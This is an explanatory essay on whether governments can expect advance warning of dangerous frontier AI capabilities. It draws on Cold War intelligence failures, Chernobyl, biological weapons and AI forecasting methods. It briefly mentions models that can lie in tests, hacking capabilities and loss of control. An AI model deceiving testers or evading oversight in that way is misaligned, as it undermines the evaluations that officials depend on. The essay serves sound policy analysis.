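# Whether governments can expect advance warning of dangerous AI capabilities or deployments

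## What counts as advance warning?

In AI policy, advance warning is information that reaches a government before a dangerous capability can cause harm and is specific enough to act on. A dangerous capability is one that could cause large-scale harm if people misused it or lost control of it, such as the ability to break into well-defended computer networks or help make a biological weapon. These capabilities tend to appear first in frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time. A few private companies build these models and governments mostly do not, so governments depend on what the companies tell them and what they can observe from outside.

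The information also has to reach government officials. *Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025), a study of why intelligence warnings succeed or fail, quotes the warning specialist Cynthia Grabo: "Warning that exists only in the mind of the analyst is useless." An engineer's knowledge of what a model can do is just as useless as a warning if the engineer tells no official. Even public information can fail to reach officials. When the Chinese company DeepSeek launched its R1 model in 2025, it shocked American policymakers but few AI researchers, according to *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise* (Langan Riekhof and Lin, 2026). The signs were in published papers and patents, but officials did not talk often enough with the people who read them.

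### The life of a frontier model

Before training a model, a developer decides how much computing power to use, then buys or rents the chips and the data centres to hold them. Outsiders can see a fair amount of this, because chip orders, construction sites and investment rounds are hard to hide. At this stage a government can learn that a large project is under way, but little about what the model will be able to do. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, describes such inputs as comparatively observable but crude, because the same amount of computing can produce quite different abilities and companies often keep the key figures to themselves.

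The developer then trains the model, using computers to adjust its parameters (the many numbers that determine its behaviour) on huge quantities of data. Staff watch the model's scores improve during training, while people outside see almost nothing. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that if officials cannot see into development, a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before they knew it existed. Even the developer cannot fully predict a new model's abilities from the last one, because most abilities improve gradually as models grow, but some jump sharply.

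Testing is the first stage at which anyone can show that a particular model has a particular dangerous ability. The usual tool is a capability evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do, run by its developer, a government body or an independent evaluator. The results depend heavily on elicitation, the work of drawing out the model's best performance. The developer sees the results first, followed by any outsiders it has given access. These may include the two government bodies that matter most here: the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US Commerce Department, and its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

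Tests give better evidence that a model can do something than that it can't. *AI governance challenges part 1*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, uses lying as an example. If a model lies in one test out of a hundred, the testers know that it can lie, but if it lies in none, they know only that it did not lie in those tests.

Internal deployment is a company's use of its own model, for example to write code or run experiments, before or instead of releasing it to outsiders. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that staff often use versions with fewer safeguards and wider permissions than any customer would get. Internal use doesn't generate the user reports, press coverage, academic analysis and scrutiny from competitors that a product on the market does, so officials know only what the company chooses to disclose.

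Some developers next give access to the model to selected partners, perhaps security firms, large customers or a government agency. More people then know what it can do, though confidentiality agreements may keep them from talking. A government learns a good deal if it is one of these partners, but otherwise it may learn nothing.

Once a model is released publicly, anyone can try it, so a government can know at least what any customer knows. Users also find things that the testers missed. CFG reports that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the developer Anthropic, has said that some of a model's abilities are discovered only after a million people have it. ChatGPT reached a million users in five days.

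The last stage is copying, when rivals build models of similar ability. Some release them as open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, and nobody can undo such a release. According to UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the leading open-weight models of mid-2026 performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the institute had measured a gap of six to ten months. The research group Epoch AI also tracks the gap, and its *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months for cyber in October 2026, so it is unclear whether the gap is still shrinking. UK AISI rightly describes this gap as time for defenders to prepare.

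In nearly all of these stages the developer knows first because it holds the model. It runs the earliest tests, reads the logs and decides who else gets access. It also has commercial reasons to keep quiet. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) argues that the resulting imbalance of information prevents policymakers from assessing the risks. Other dangerous industries work differently. Kwon and Casper note that American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site, and that drug companies must submit their trial protocols to the regulator before testing begins. But a government can be better informed than the developer about matters beyond the model itself, such as which criminal groups want such a tool or how old the software in a regional hospital is.

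### Kinds of warning

Advance warning can be about a capability (what a model can do) or a deployment (who will use it, and when), and a government may get one kind of warning without the other. For example, a ministry may read in the press that a company will launch a model next Tuesday without knowing that the model can find unknown flaws in banking software. Or it may see the test results without knowing when, or whether, the company will release the model.

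Sarma and colleagues similarly distinguish between when a capability first exists (probably inside the company that built it), when it is used in widespread products, and when it has measurable effects on society. Each leaves a different amount of time to respond. Labour and education policy can wait for effects in the economy. They argue that security policy should respond to the capability itself, because a dangerous ability can matter before many people have it. That seems right, but it is difficult for governments because the first stage is the one they are worst placed to observe.

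Warning can also be general ("such systems are coming") or specific ("this model, this month"). Intelligence agencies have long distinguished the two as strategic and tactical warning. In *Strategic Warning*, a paper for the CIA's school of analysis, Jack Davis (2003) illustrates the distinction with a homeowner who cannot know which night a burglar will come but can still fit better locks and an alarm. Davis also reports an argument among intelligence scholars that a well-prepared government with no notice of an attack will limit the damage better than an unprepared one that has been told. On this view, warning exists to limit damage, and avoiding surprise is only one way to do that.

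General warnings are hard to act on because precautions cost money now, the danger may never arrive, and officials hear of more plausible dangers than they can pay to prevent. A specific warning makes the choice easier but usually arrives later, since nobody can describe a model's abilities in detail before there is a model to test. It may also be incomplete. Langan Riekhof and Lin list five things about a technology that can catch decision makers unprepared: its emergence, timing, application, diffusion and wider implications. Notice of a launch date covers only emergence and timing. Officials who knew the launch date of hobby drones would still not have known that these drones, built for aerial photography, would drop grenades in Ukraine.

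### Lead time and response time

Lead time is the time between a government receiving a warning and the harm becoming possible. Response time is the time the government needs to decide on a measure and carry it out. If $L$ is the lead time, $D$ the time to decide and $M$ the time to carry out the measure, the warning comes early enough when

$$L > D + M.$$

Suppose a developer tells a government that its new model can break into the control systems of water utilities, and that equally capable models will be widely available in 120 days. Ministers take 30 days to decide what to do. They choose to repair the vulnerable software at every utility, which takes another 180 days. The response time is 210 days and the lead time is 120, so the repairs are finished 90 days too late.

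Even if ministers acted within the hour, the repairs would finish 60 days late. The government needs the warning 90 days sooner, a quicker defence, or a slower spread of the capability. Delaying the developer's launch might give it more time, but only if the copies depend on that launch, since a rival working independently would carry on. A late warning can still reduce the harm. By day 120 the repair crews have had 90 of their 180 days, and if they began with the largest cities, they may already have prevented the worst of it.

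The numbers are invented, but 120 days is close to a real interval. Epoch AI found in May that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months in overall capability. UK AISI's range for cyber abilities goes up to seven months, which would give the imaginary government roughly as much time as it needed. Both intervals run from one public release to another, so a government gets some extra weeks or months if it learns of a capability during testing, but no extra time if it first learns when the product goes on sale. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) makes the general point that society's ability to protect itself depends on the time between developers disclosing a capability to governments and malicious or irresponsible actors obtaining it.

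A warning can be early enough for one measure and too late for another, because response times vary widely. Asking a company to hold back a launch may take a few days. Repairing infrastructure can take years because some systems cannot stop running for an update, some software comes from firms that no longer exist, and some equipment works only with old programs. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) calls this delay "patch lag." Publishing a fix can also help attackers exploit the flaw before users receive the fix. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that an open-weight model, GLM-5.3, had turned Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each.

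The time between important capability changes reaching deployment also matters. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) compares this interval, $\tau_{\rm AI}$, with the time needed to assess those changes and respond adequately, $\tau_{\rm response}$. When $\tau_{\rm AI} < \tau_{\rm response}$, the next change arrives while the government is still dealing with the previous one, so it cannot treat each warning as a separate emergency followed by a quiet period. The government is not necessarily falling further behind, since existing safeguards may already cover the new ability and some changes are small.

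One answer is to do the slow work of preparing before any specific warning comes. Australia's defence planners took this approach to ordinary military threats in 2020. According to Air University, the US Air Force's centre for professional education, they concluded that the country could no longer rely on strategic warning time to build up its forces, and so had to be better prepared from the start.

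### Four possible outcomes

A warning can be right or wrong, and so can the absence of one.

| | The danger is real | The danger is not there |
|---|---|---|
| **A warning reaches the government** | Correct warning | False alarm |
| **No warning reaches it** | Miss | Correct silence |

The table leaves out timing. In the water example, the warning was correct but 90 days late. Ikani would also object to such neat categories, and prefers to grade warnings from full success to complete failure on three criteria: whether the analysis was accurate and timely, whether it reached the right people, and whether they were willing to take it seriously.

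It can be hard to tell which box a case belongs in. If a government hears of a danger and repairs its networks in time, no attack succeeds, and the warning looks like a false alarm from outside. Correct silence is no easier to confirm, because a test that finds no danger can mean either that the model is harmless or that the test is poor. This confusion matters because, as Davis observes, officials remember warnings that came to nothing and are slower to act on the next one. But a government that demands near-certainty before anyone raises the alarm will miss more real dangers. Where real dangers are rare, most of the alarms from even a good test may be false.

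### The case for government monitoring

In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), published before ChatGPT's release, Jess Whittlestone of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and Jack Clark of Anthropic argued that governments should gather this kind of information themselves. They wrote that facial recognition and deepfakes had caught governments off guard even though both had been in development for more than a decade. They also argued that officials relied mainly on occasional meetings with experts to learn about AI, which was too slow and haphazard.

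Their remedy was measurement and monitoring. Measurement meant gathering information that reduces uncertainty about a question, such as how well a system performs a task. Monitoring meant repeating the measurement over time to detect changes. Governments would track published research, benchmark scores and the use of computing power, and would test systems already on the market. A sudden rise in papers on AI for cyberattacks, for instance, might prompt a government to spend more on defence. Since language models' abilities depend heavily on the computing power used to train them, governments could watch where large amounts of it were in use to see who was about to build something powerful. They predicted that if governments did none of this, the gap in knowledge between governments and companies would widen, and surprises would lead to hurried and badly informed laws.

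This plan works well for general warning, but the authors deliberately left a large gap in specific warning. They say in a footnote that governments should not seek more access to company information than an ordinary customer could expect, although elsewhere they allow that industry and government might share confidential information about emerging security threats. An ordinary customer first sees a model when it goes on sale. By then the company has finished its first tests and may have been using the model internally for months, so the only lead time left is the time before copies appear.

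## How did governments fare with earlier dangerous technologies?

Since the 1940s, governments have sought advance warning of weapons, rockets and reactors that others were building out of sight. The American record is the easiest to study because the United States has declassified many of its Cold War intelligence estimates, so historians can compare what officials expected with what happened. In several of the best-known cases, officials knew that a development was possible but were badly wrong about when it would happen, or had no estimate of the date.

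### The first Soviet atomic bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. American analysts had been trying to predict the date for almost three years, and *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces their estimates through CIA reports. In October 1946 the analysts expected a bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 they had settled on mid-1953 as the most probable date and mid-1950 as the earliest, and they repeated this estimate on 24 August 1949, five days before the test. Burr (2009) found in declassified papers that they repeated it again on 20 September, three weeks after the test, when another part of the government was close to proving that it had happened. The test came a little under four years before their most probable date, though Langan Riekhof and Lin put the error at five years or more.

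The analysts could not observe the Soviet programme directly, so they estimated its progress from its supplies. The United States and Britain controlled most of the world's rich uranium ore, and Western governments restricted exports of the equipment needed to process it. The Soviets were mining usable deposits in the Urals by 1946, although prewar geological surveys had suggested that they had too little ore of their own for a large programme.

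The CIA had good evidence that the ore figures were wrong. In December 1946 a chemical engineer at a plant in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant had begun making very pure calcium, which can be used to separate uranium metal from ore. By January the plant was shipping 30 tons a month, at a time when the United States made three to five tons a year. So much calcium of that purity had no use outside a nuclear programme. The CIA calculated that it was enough to produce 60 tons of uranium metal a month, far more than the known ore could supply, but the analysts chose to believe the ore figures. Even their worst case, in which the Soviets kept pace with the wartime American project, put the first Soviet bomb no earlier than January 1950.

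They also based their estimates of Soviet progress on the pace of the American project, although the Soviets had advantages that the Americans had lacked. Soviet spies had stolen enough information to save a year or two, according to Burr, and Soviet scientists knew for certain that a bomb would work. The question also got little attention. Steury counted about 80 estimates from the responsible CIA office between 1946 and 1949, and none was devoted to atomic energy.

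The government found out about the test when it did because in 1947 General Eisenhower, then the Army's chief of staff, had ordered the air force to build a system for detecting foreign nuclear explosions. On 3 September 1949 a weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska collected radioactive debris on its filters. This was the system's 112th alert, and earthquakes and other natural events had caused the first 111. Further flights, rainwater samples and laboratory analysis confirmed that the debris came from a bomb. President Truman announced the test on 23 September, 25 days after it happened.

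Although 111 of the detector's 112 alerts were false, it was still useful because checking an alert took only some more flights and laboratory work. Nobody had to make a major decision until the evidence was strong.

The surprise also did less damage than it might have, because the Soviet Union took years after the test to build an arsenal. Burr notes that it had only a handful of deliverable weapons by the end of 1951 and began producing them in quantity in 1953. This gave American officials time to respond. By April 1950 they had written NSC 68, a report calling for a huge increase in military spending.

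### Sputnik

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, and the American press accused the CIA of missing it. In *Sputnik and US Intelligence*, Ryan and Keeley (2017) reviewed what the agency had told the White House. The CIA estimated in December 1955 that the Soviets could orbit a simple satellite by 1958, and in March 1957 it moved that date up to 1957. Its director, Allen Dulles, briefed President Eisenhower and the National Security Council on the subject several times.

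The CIA did not know when the Soviets would launch a satellite. Dulles wrote in July 1957 that the evidence was too thin to put a probability on the timing. Twelve days later the agency received a report that a Soviet scientist had said the launch would be in September or October. But on 30 September it published a report from a conference in Washington that gave the impression that nothing was imminent. The launch came on the last day of that conference. In 1958 CIA reviewers admitted that the analysts had said the Soviets *could* orbit a satellite in 1957 but had not predicted that they *would*. Warning of an AI capability differs from warning of a deployment in the same way.

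Knowing the exact date of Sputnik's launch would probably have changed little, because Eisenhower had decided not to race. In September 1954, the CIA official Richard Bissell had urged the United States to launch a satellite first for the sake of prestige. Eisenhower had about three years' notice but used it to pursue other goals. He chose Vanguard, a navy project that carried better scientific instruments and kept the satellite separate from secret missile work. It could not be ready before 1958, a year later than a rival army proposal.

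The public and most of Congress had no such notice. The congressional committee on atomic energy received five CIA briefings on Soviet missiles in 1956 and 1957, but the records of those briefings do not mention a satellite. Eisenhower could not easily calm the panic over Sputnik because his confidence rested partly on photographs from secret U-2 spy flights. He had been warned about how people would react, which was the most important warning in this case, but he had discounted it.

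Ryan and Keeley published in the CIA's own journal, and not everyone accepts their account. The intelligence historian Vince Houghton, quoted in Code and Dagger's *CIA to Release New Sputnik Documents* (2017), suspected that some such documents exist to protect the people who wrote them. The National Security Archive (2020), a research group that publishes declassified records, still counts the Sputnik launches among the Soviet breakthroughs that American intelligence missed. The estimates predate the launch, so the White House almost certainly had a general warning. Ryan and Keeley go further and say that officials were not surprised at all, which is hard to reconcile with the report of 30 September.

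### India's nuclear tests

India tested nuclear devices in May 1974 and May 1998. American intelligence had studied the programme since 1958 but gave no warning of either test. Richelson (2006), in *U.S. Intelligence and the Indian Bomb*, found the two official post-mortems strikingly similar. In 1974 the subject had low priority and the agencies did not share enough information. According to the National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974*, reporting on the programme declined in the 20 months before the test. State Department analysts had predicted in early 1972 that India could prepare a test without American intelligence noticing.

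The United States had an apparent success between the two failures, in late 1995, when its satellites photographed preparations for a nuclear test at Pokhran, India's test site. The pictures were hard to interpret, and Burr (2013) published emails in which analysts puzzled over cables that kept changing shape. The American government acted anyway. In December its ambassador showed one of the photographs to the Indian prime minister's principal secretary and warned that a test would backfire, and President Clinton telephoned the prime minister, Narasimha Rao. No test followed, but it is uncertain how much the warning contributed, because Rao had authorised only the preparations and had his own doubts about nuclear weapons.

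India also learned from the protest what the satellites could see. In March 1998 a new government took office under the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), whose manifesto had promised to "induct" nuclear weapons. Its ministers told American visitors that they planned nothing hasty and were reviewing national security policy. Meanwhile, a small circle of officials prepared the tests and hid the work from satellites. India conducted the tests on 11 and 13 May, and Pakistan responded with its own on 28 May. The following month George Tenet, the director of the CIA, told the press, "We did not get it right."

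Tenet had given David Jeremiah, a retired admiral, ten days to find out why. Jeremiah's report is secret, but the CIA released a transcript of the press conference where he presented it (CIA 1998). His main explanation was that intelligence analysts and policymakers had both assumed the BJP would behave like a Western party that makes a bold promise in a campaign and drops it once in office. They could not see why India would give up the economic benefits of restraint.

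The agencies also collected far more satellite imagery than anyone had time to examine, and only one analyst was regularly assigned to the problem. For the review, Jeremiah put ten analysts on it for five days, and with hindsight they could piece together signs that something was going on. But similar activity had been visible at the site since the early 1990s. Pakistani politicians claimed to have warned the United States, but Jeremiah told a reporter that they had been giving such warnings since about 1974.

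When asked whether better intelligence could have prevented the tests, he said he thought it could not. A government can know about something in advance and still be unable to stop it. With a few weeks' warning, the government might still have planned its sanctions or tried to influence Pakistan, whose response it feared.

### Chernobyl

A reactor at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government did not tell its neighbours. Two days later, radiation monitors at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden went off as workers walked through the gate, and the operators first suspected their own reactors.

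The Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection's *Chernobyl* (1986) gives an almost hour-by-hour account of what happened next. Other sites also reported high readings. At 12.15 Sweden's defence research institute, which ran a network of air filters for detecting nuclear weapons tests, learned of the plant's presumed leak. Its scientists analysed the latest filter from Stockholm and found a mixture of radioactive elements that pointed to a reactor accident. That morning's wind data showed that the air had come from the western Soviet Union, and by about one o'clock they had a list of five possible sites, including Chernobyl. According to a press report from the time, *Soviet Announces Nuclear Accident at Electric Plant*, Soviet authorities kept denying any knowledge of a problem until they announced the accident on television at nine that evening.

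Sweden could have known about the fallout from Chernobyl sooner. Some of its permanent radiation stations recorded a rise on 27 April 1986, but nobody began collecting their data systematically until the alarm at the Forsmark nuclear plant about a day later. There was still time to protect the milk supply. Officials had farmers in contaminated areas keep their cows indoors, and radioactive iodine in dairy milk stayed well below the limit.

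Governments responded unusually quickly to the Chernobyl accident, adopting a convention on early notification five months later. It entered into force on 27 October 1986, and the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* lists 136 parties. The treaty text, reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), requires a state to notify "forthwith" any country an accident may physically affect, and to give the accident's time, nature and location.

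However, the convention requires a state to report only after an accident, so a state that is merely running a dangerous reactor has nothing to report. It also depends on the state being willing to admit the accident. In 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive by-product of nuclear fuel. The International Atomic Energy Agency collected data from its members, and none declared an accident or said it knew of a source.

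### Surprises in biology

Biological weapons work leaves much fainter traces. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then expanded its own programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. In 1979 anthrax killed more than 60 people in Sverdlovsk. American officials suspected a leak from a military laboratory, the Soviet government blamed tainted meat, and Western scientists argued about the cause for over a decade.

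Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, employed tens of thousands of people, but its scale became clear to Western governments only after people who had run parts of it left. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed an institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989, about fifteen years after the programme was founded. Ken Alibek, its former first deputy director, reached the United States in 1992. Western governments had been able to observe the buildings by satellite all along, but a facility for producing plague looks much like a vaccine plant from above.

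The gene-edited babies of 2018 surprised regulators on a much smaller scale. Scientists had discussed for years that someone might use CRISPR, already a famous technique, on human embryos and let them develop. Chinese guidelines already forbade it. That November, news broke that He Jiankui, a researcher in Shenzhen, had edited embryos to try to make children resistant to HIV, and that twin girls had been born. Several scientists abroad had known about the plan for months, and at least one had known of the pregnancy. The national health authorities ordered an investigation after the press reported the births.

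The general warning about gene-edited babies was about as good as such warnings get. Some people also knew of He Jiankui's specific project in advance, but that warning did not reach anyone with the power to intervene. A Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison in December 2019. China's criminal code did not expressly cover implanting gene-edited embryos until March 2021, more than two years after news of his experiment broke.

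### A warning that came early

Scientists sometimes go to the government first. On 2 August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt that the physicist Leo Szilard had largely drafted. Einstein warned that a nuclear chain reaction in uranium might make extremely powerful bombs possible, and noted that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized. He asked for closer contact between the government and the physicists, faster experiments and a secure supply of ore.

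Einstein's letter took ten weeks to reach Roosevelt because Alexander Sachs, the financier who had agreed to deliver it, did not get to present it until 11 October 1939. The new Advisory Committee on Uranium met ten days later, but very little happened after that, and the committee's first grant for experiments was $6,000. Roosevelt approved a serious effort to develop the bomb in October 1941, and the army set up the Manhattan Project in August 1942, three years after Einstein signed the letter.

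A more specific warning helped to end the delay. In 1941 the British MAUD Committee concluded that a bomb was feasible, estimated that it would need about 25 pounds of uranium-235, and thought that the material for the first one could be ready by the end of 1943. Nobody had such figures in 1939, so Szilard could not have offered them then.

The letter was right that a bomb was possible, but the German bomb it warned about never came close to existing. The government eventually responded by building the weapon itself, so scientists who tell officials about a dangerous capability in the hope of containing it may instead prompt the government to develop it.

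### Why warnings fail

Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962) gives the classic explanation. Wohlstetter found that American officials had plenty of signs of a Japanese attack in 1941, but that these signals lay among many more irrelevant or misleading reports, which she called noise. The signals are easy to pick out afterwards because everyone knows what to look for. India's 1998 nuclear tests fit this explanation well, since years of activity at Pokhran had made the preparations look routine. The explanation does not fit the Bitterfeld calcium, a signal that analysts noticed and understood but discarded because it contradicted a number they trusted.

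Richard Betts argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that intelligence failures are inevitable. Evidence about a hostile country's plans is usually ambiguous, so busy leaders, as much as analysts, interpret it in light of what they already believe. Reforms bring problems of their own. If analysts warn more readily, false alarms multiply and leaders stop listening. If an agency appoints a devil's advocate, colleagues learn to ignore the role.

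Jeremiah's review led to the kind of reform that Betts distrusted. Jeremiah wanted agencies to bring in outside experts and people who would argue the opposite case. Best (1998), in *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests*, written for the US Congress, thought this might help but expected the mental habits to persist. Best also noted that a respected academic specialist on India had written in *Foreign Affairs*, in the same month as the tests, that the BJP was unlikely to go openly nuclear. Consulting an outside expert could therefore easily have confirmed the agencies' mistake.

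Erik Dahl's *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013) compares attacks that succeeded with attacks that governments prevented. General warnings were common even before the attacks that succeeded. Governments prevented attacks when they had precise information about a particular plot and leaders who were willing to listen. Dahl therefore disagrees with Wohlstetter. He argues that governments usually have too few good signals, and that sorting through the noise with more imagination will not supply them. The satellite photograph of 1995 fits Dahl's account because it gave the ambassador specific evidence to present. Sputnik illustrates the need for willing leaders, because precise information would have been wasted on a president who had already decided that coming second was acceptable.

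Ikani grades warnings on a five-level scale (full success, near success, a moderate mixture, significant failure and complete failure) rather than simply as successes or failures, with separate grades for analysis, delivery and reception. Ikani counts the American warning before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 as a success, even though the invasion went ahead, because it was accurate and the Biden administration accepted it. The French and German governments also received American warnings but did not believe them, partly because they remembered the false intelligence about Iraq's weapons twenty years earlier.

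Applied to five of the cases above, the scheme gives roughly these results. The grades are a matter of judgement.

| Case | Analysis | Delivery | Reception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium letter, 1939 | Moderate | Near success | Moderate |
| Soviet bomb, 1949 | Significant failure | Full success | Full success |
| Sputnik, 1957 | Near success | Moderate | Moderate |
| India, 1995 | Near success | Full success | Full success |
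| India, 1998 | Complete failure | Nothing to deliver | Nothing to receive |

The scheme is useful for locating the fault. Better spying would not have solved the main problem in 1957, nor would a more attentive president have solved the one in 1998. But the grades cannot simply be added up, as those for 1949 show. A wrong estimate that reaches the president promptly and is believed may do more harm than one that gets lost.

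Ikani also draws on the political scientist James Wirtz's idea that after a certain point a warning loses value with every hour, because defences take time to mobilise. The last messages about Pearl Harbor arrived on the morning of the attack, when it may already have been too late for effective military action because the lead time was shorter than the response time.

### How common are sudden jumps?

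These cases are famous because they went wrong. Ikani notes that scholars study intelligence successes much less than failures, partly because successes are less visible and often stay classified. These cases therefore cannot show how often governments are surprised, or how often a technology advances suddenly without warning.

*Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), by the research group AI Impacts, examined 37 technological trends, such as the power of explosives and the length of bridges, for single advances that brought more progress than a century at the previous rate would have. The researchers found ten clear cases, among them the first nuclear weapons, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic and the George Washington Bridge. About a third of the trends contained at least one such jump. The researchers had picked many of the trends because someone suspected a jump, so the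 share for technology in general is probably lower.

Very large leaps are uncommon but real. Their rarity is mildly reassuring for anyone who hopes to forecast from trends, but it is a poor guide to whether governments will be surprised. The George Washington Bridge was a very large leap, but it hardly surprised New York's officials, because it took four years to build in full view. The Soviet bomb surprised Washington, although it was not a leap for the technology, since the United States had exploded one four years earlier. A government can follow a trend correctly and still be surprised by who acquires a technology and when.

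### How far the comparison with AI goes

Nuclear tests and the Chernobyl accident released radioactive dust that crossed borders, where governments with air filters could identify it. Physical detection had limits, however, and foreign seismographs did not register the two tests that India announced for 13 May 1998. A frontier AI model emits nothing comparable, and no instrument outside the data centre can detect whether it has learned to hack a bank. In this respect AI is closer to the Soviet biological weapons programme, which was hidden in ordinary-looking buildings until insiders eventually revealed it.

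Governments cannot observe an AI capability directly, and counting computer chips is a useful but fallible way to estimate it. The CIA estimated Soviet nuclear progress from uranium supplies in much the same way. Its estimate failed because the Soviets had more ore than the surveys showed and made do with poor ore, while analysts trusted export controls to hold them back. A chip count could likewise underestimate a developer that gets unusually good results from modest hardware. DeepSeek shocked Americans in 2025 because they, too, had assumed limits on what China could do. Once one company has shown that a model can do something, its rivals also benefit from knowing that the effort can succeed.

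A government that learned of a dangerous AI model only from its first use could not count on having as much time to respond as Truman had after the first Soviet nuclear test. The Soviet Union needed about four years to go from that test to producing bombs in quantity, because each bomb required more plutonium and factory work. A trained model is a file, so its owner, or anyone who steals or downloads it, can run thousands of copies as soon as they have enough computers.

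Governments are in one way better placed than they were in the Cold War. Truman could not make Stalin disclose Soviet progress on the bomb, but many leading AI developers are private companies subject to the laws of the governments that want warning. These companies also employ people who, like Szilard, may want officials to know. A legal duty to report could bring out what the companies know. But a duty modeled on the Chernobyl convention would begin only after an accident. To give advance warning, it would have to begin earlier, for example with a worrying test result.

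## Can dangerous capabilities be forecast before a model exists?

A developer can report a worrying test result only once it has a model to test, so any earlier warning has to be a forecast. Forecasters can project how training error will fall as models grow, extend trends in test scores or in the length of tasks that models complete, or ask experts for dates. With these methods, they have predicted the direction of progress well but its timing much less accurately. In most of the best-documented recent cases, the capability arrived earlier than forecast.

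### Scaling laws

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge quantity of text. Its training error, called the loss, is high when it assigns a low probability to the token that actually comes next. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI showed that the loss falls along a smooth curve as developers add parameters, text and computing power. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind refined the curve in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

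$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$L$ is the loss, $N$ the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens in the training text. The loss equals a floor that no amount of training can remove, plus a penalty for having too few parameters and another for having too little text. Researchers find the constants by training many small models. Hoffmann and colleagues put $\alpha$ at 0.34, so each doubling of the number of parameters cuts the parameter penalty by about a fifth.

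A developer can therefore estimate the loss of a model it has not yet built. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company trained smaller models with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power, fitted a curve to their losses, and accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss soon after its training run began.

This is impressive, but it is of little use to a ministry. The loss is an average over all kinds of text, hardly any of it about breaking into computers, so a model could become far better at finding software flaws while its loss barely changed. The formula also leaves out much of what developers now do after this first stage, such as training models further on problems with checkable answers and letting them work for hours with software tools. OpenAI used smaller models to predict GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming problems, but it acknowledged that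 other abilities were hard to predict. On one reasoning task, bigger models had been getting worse until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

### Are sudden abilities real?

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Jason Wei and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' results. One of its examples is arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers. Versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until they reached about 13 billion parameters, and then the scores rose sharply.

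Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps result from how researchers score the tests. On one large collection of tests, more than 92% of the reported jumps appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gave partial credit. When Schaeffer and his colleagues used scoring rules that gave partial credit, many of the jumps became smooth curves.

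To see how this can happen, suppose that a cyberattack has $n$ steps, that a model gets each one right with probability $p$, and that one mistake ruins the attack. If the steps are independent, the chance of success is

$$P = p^{\,n}.$$

For an attack with 32 steps, this gives:

| Reliability at each step | Chance of completing all 32 steps |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 99% | 72% |

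Measuring the individual steps of an attack would show steady improvement and could give warning, whereas recording only completed attacks would show almost nothing until the model was about 90% reliable, and then a sudden leap.

The Stanford reply is good news for forecasters, but the jump still matters to a bank, because the probability that the whole attack succeeds does rise sharply. Forecasters also have to know in advance which steps to measure, and measure them precisely, since raising per-step reliability from 95% to 97% doubles the chance of success in this example.

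Better scoring does not remove every sudden jump in measured ability. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found tasks on which models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a certain level, even with scores that gave partial credit. Many reported jumps, but not all, are probably artefacts of scoring. A government can't tell beforehand whether a jump in a dangerous ability will be real or an artefact.

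### Trends in task length

Another approach is to measure how long a task a model can complete. Researchers time human experts on a range of tasks, give the same tasks to a model, and find the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, or 80% of the time for a stricter standard. They call this length the model's time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), from the research non-profit METR, popularised the method and found that the horizon on mostly software tasks had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

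If the horizon is $H_0$ today, the dangerous level is $H^*$ and the doubling time is $d$, then the time left is

$$T = d \times \log_2\!\left(\frac{H^*}{H_0}\right).$$

Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it can do tasks eight times as long as today's best model can. That takes three doublings, so governments would have 12 months' warning if task length doubles every four months and 21 months' if it doubles every seven. The nine-month difference is longer than the whole response time in the earlier water utilities example.

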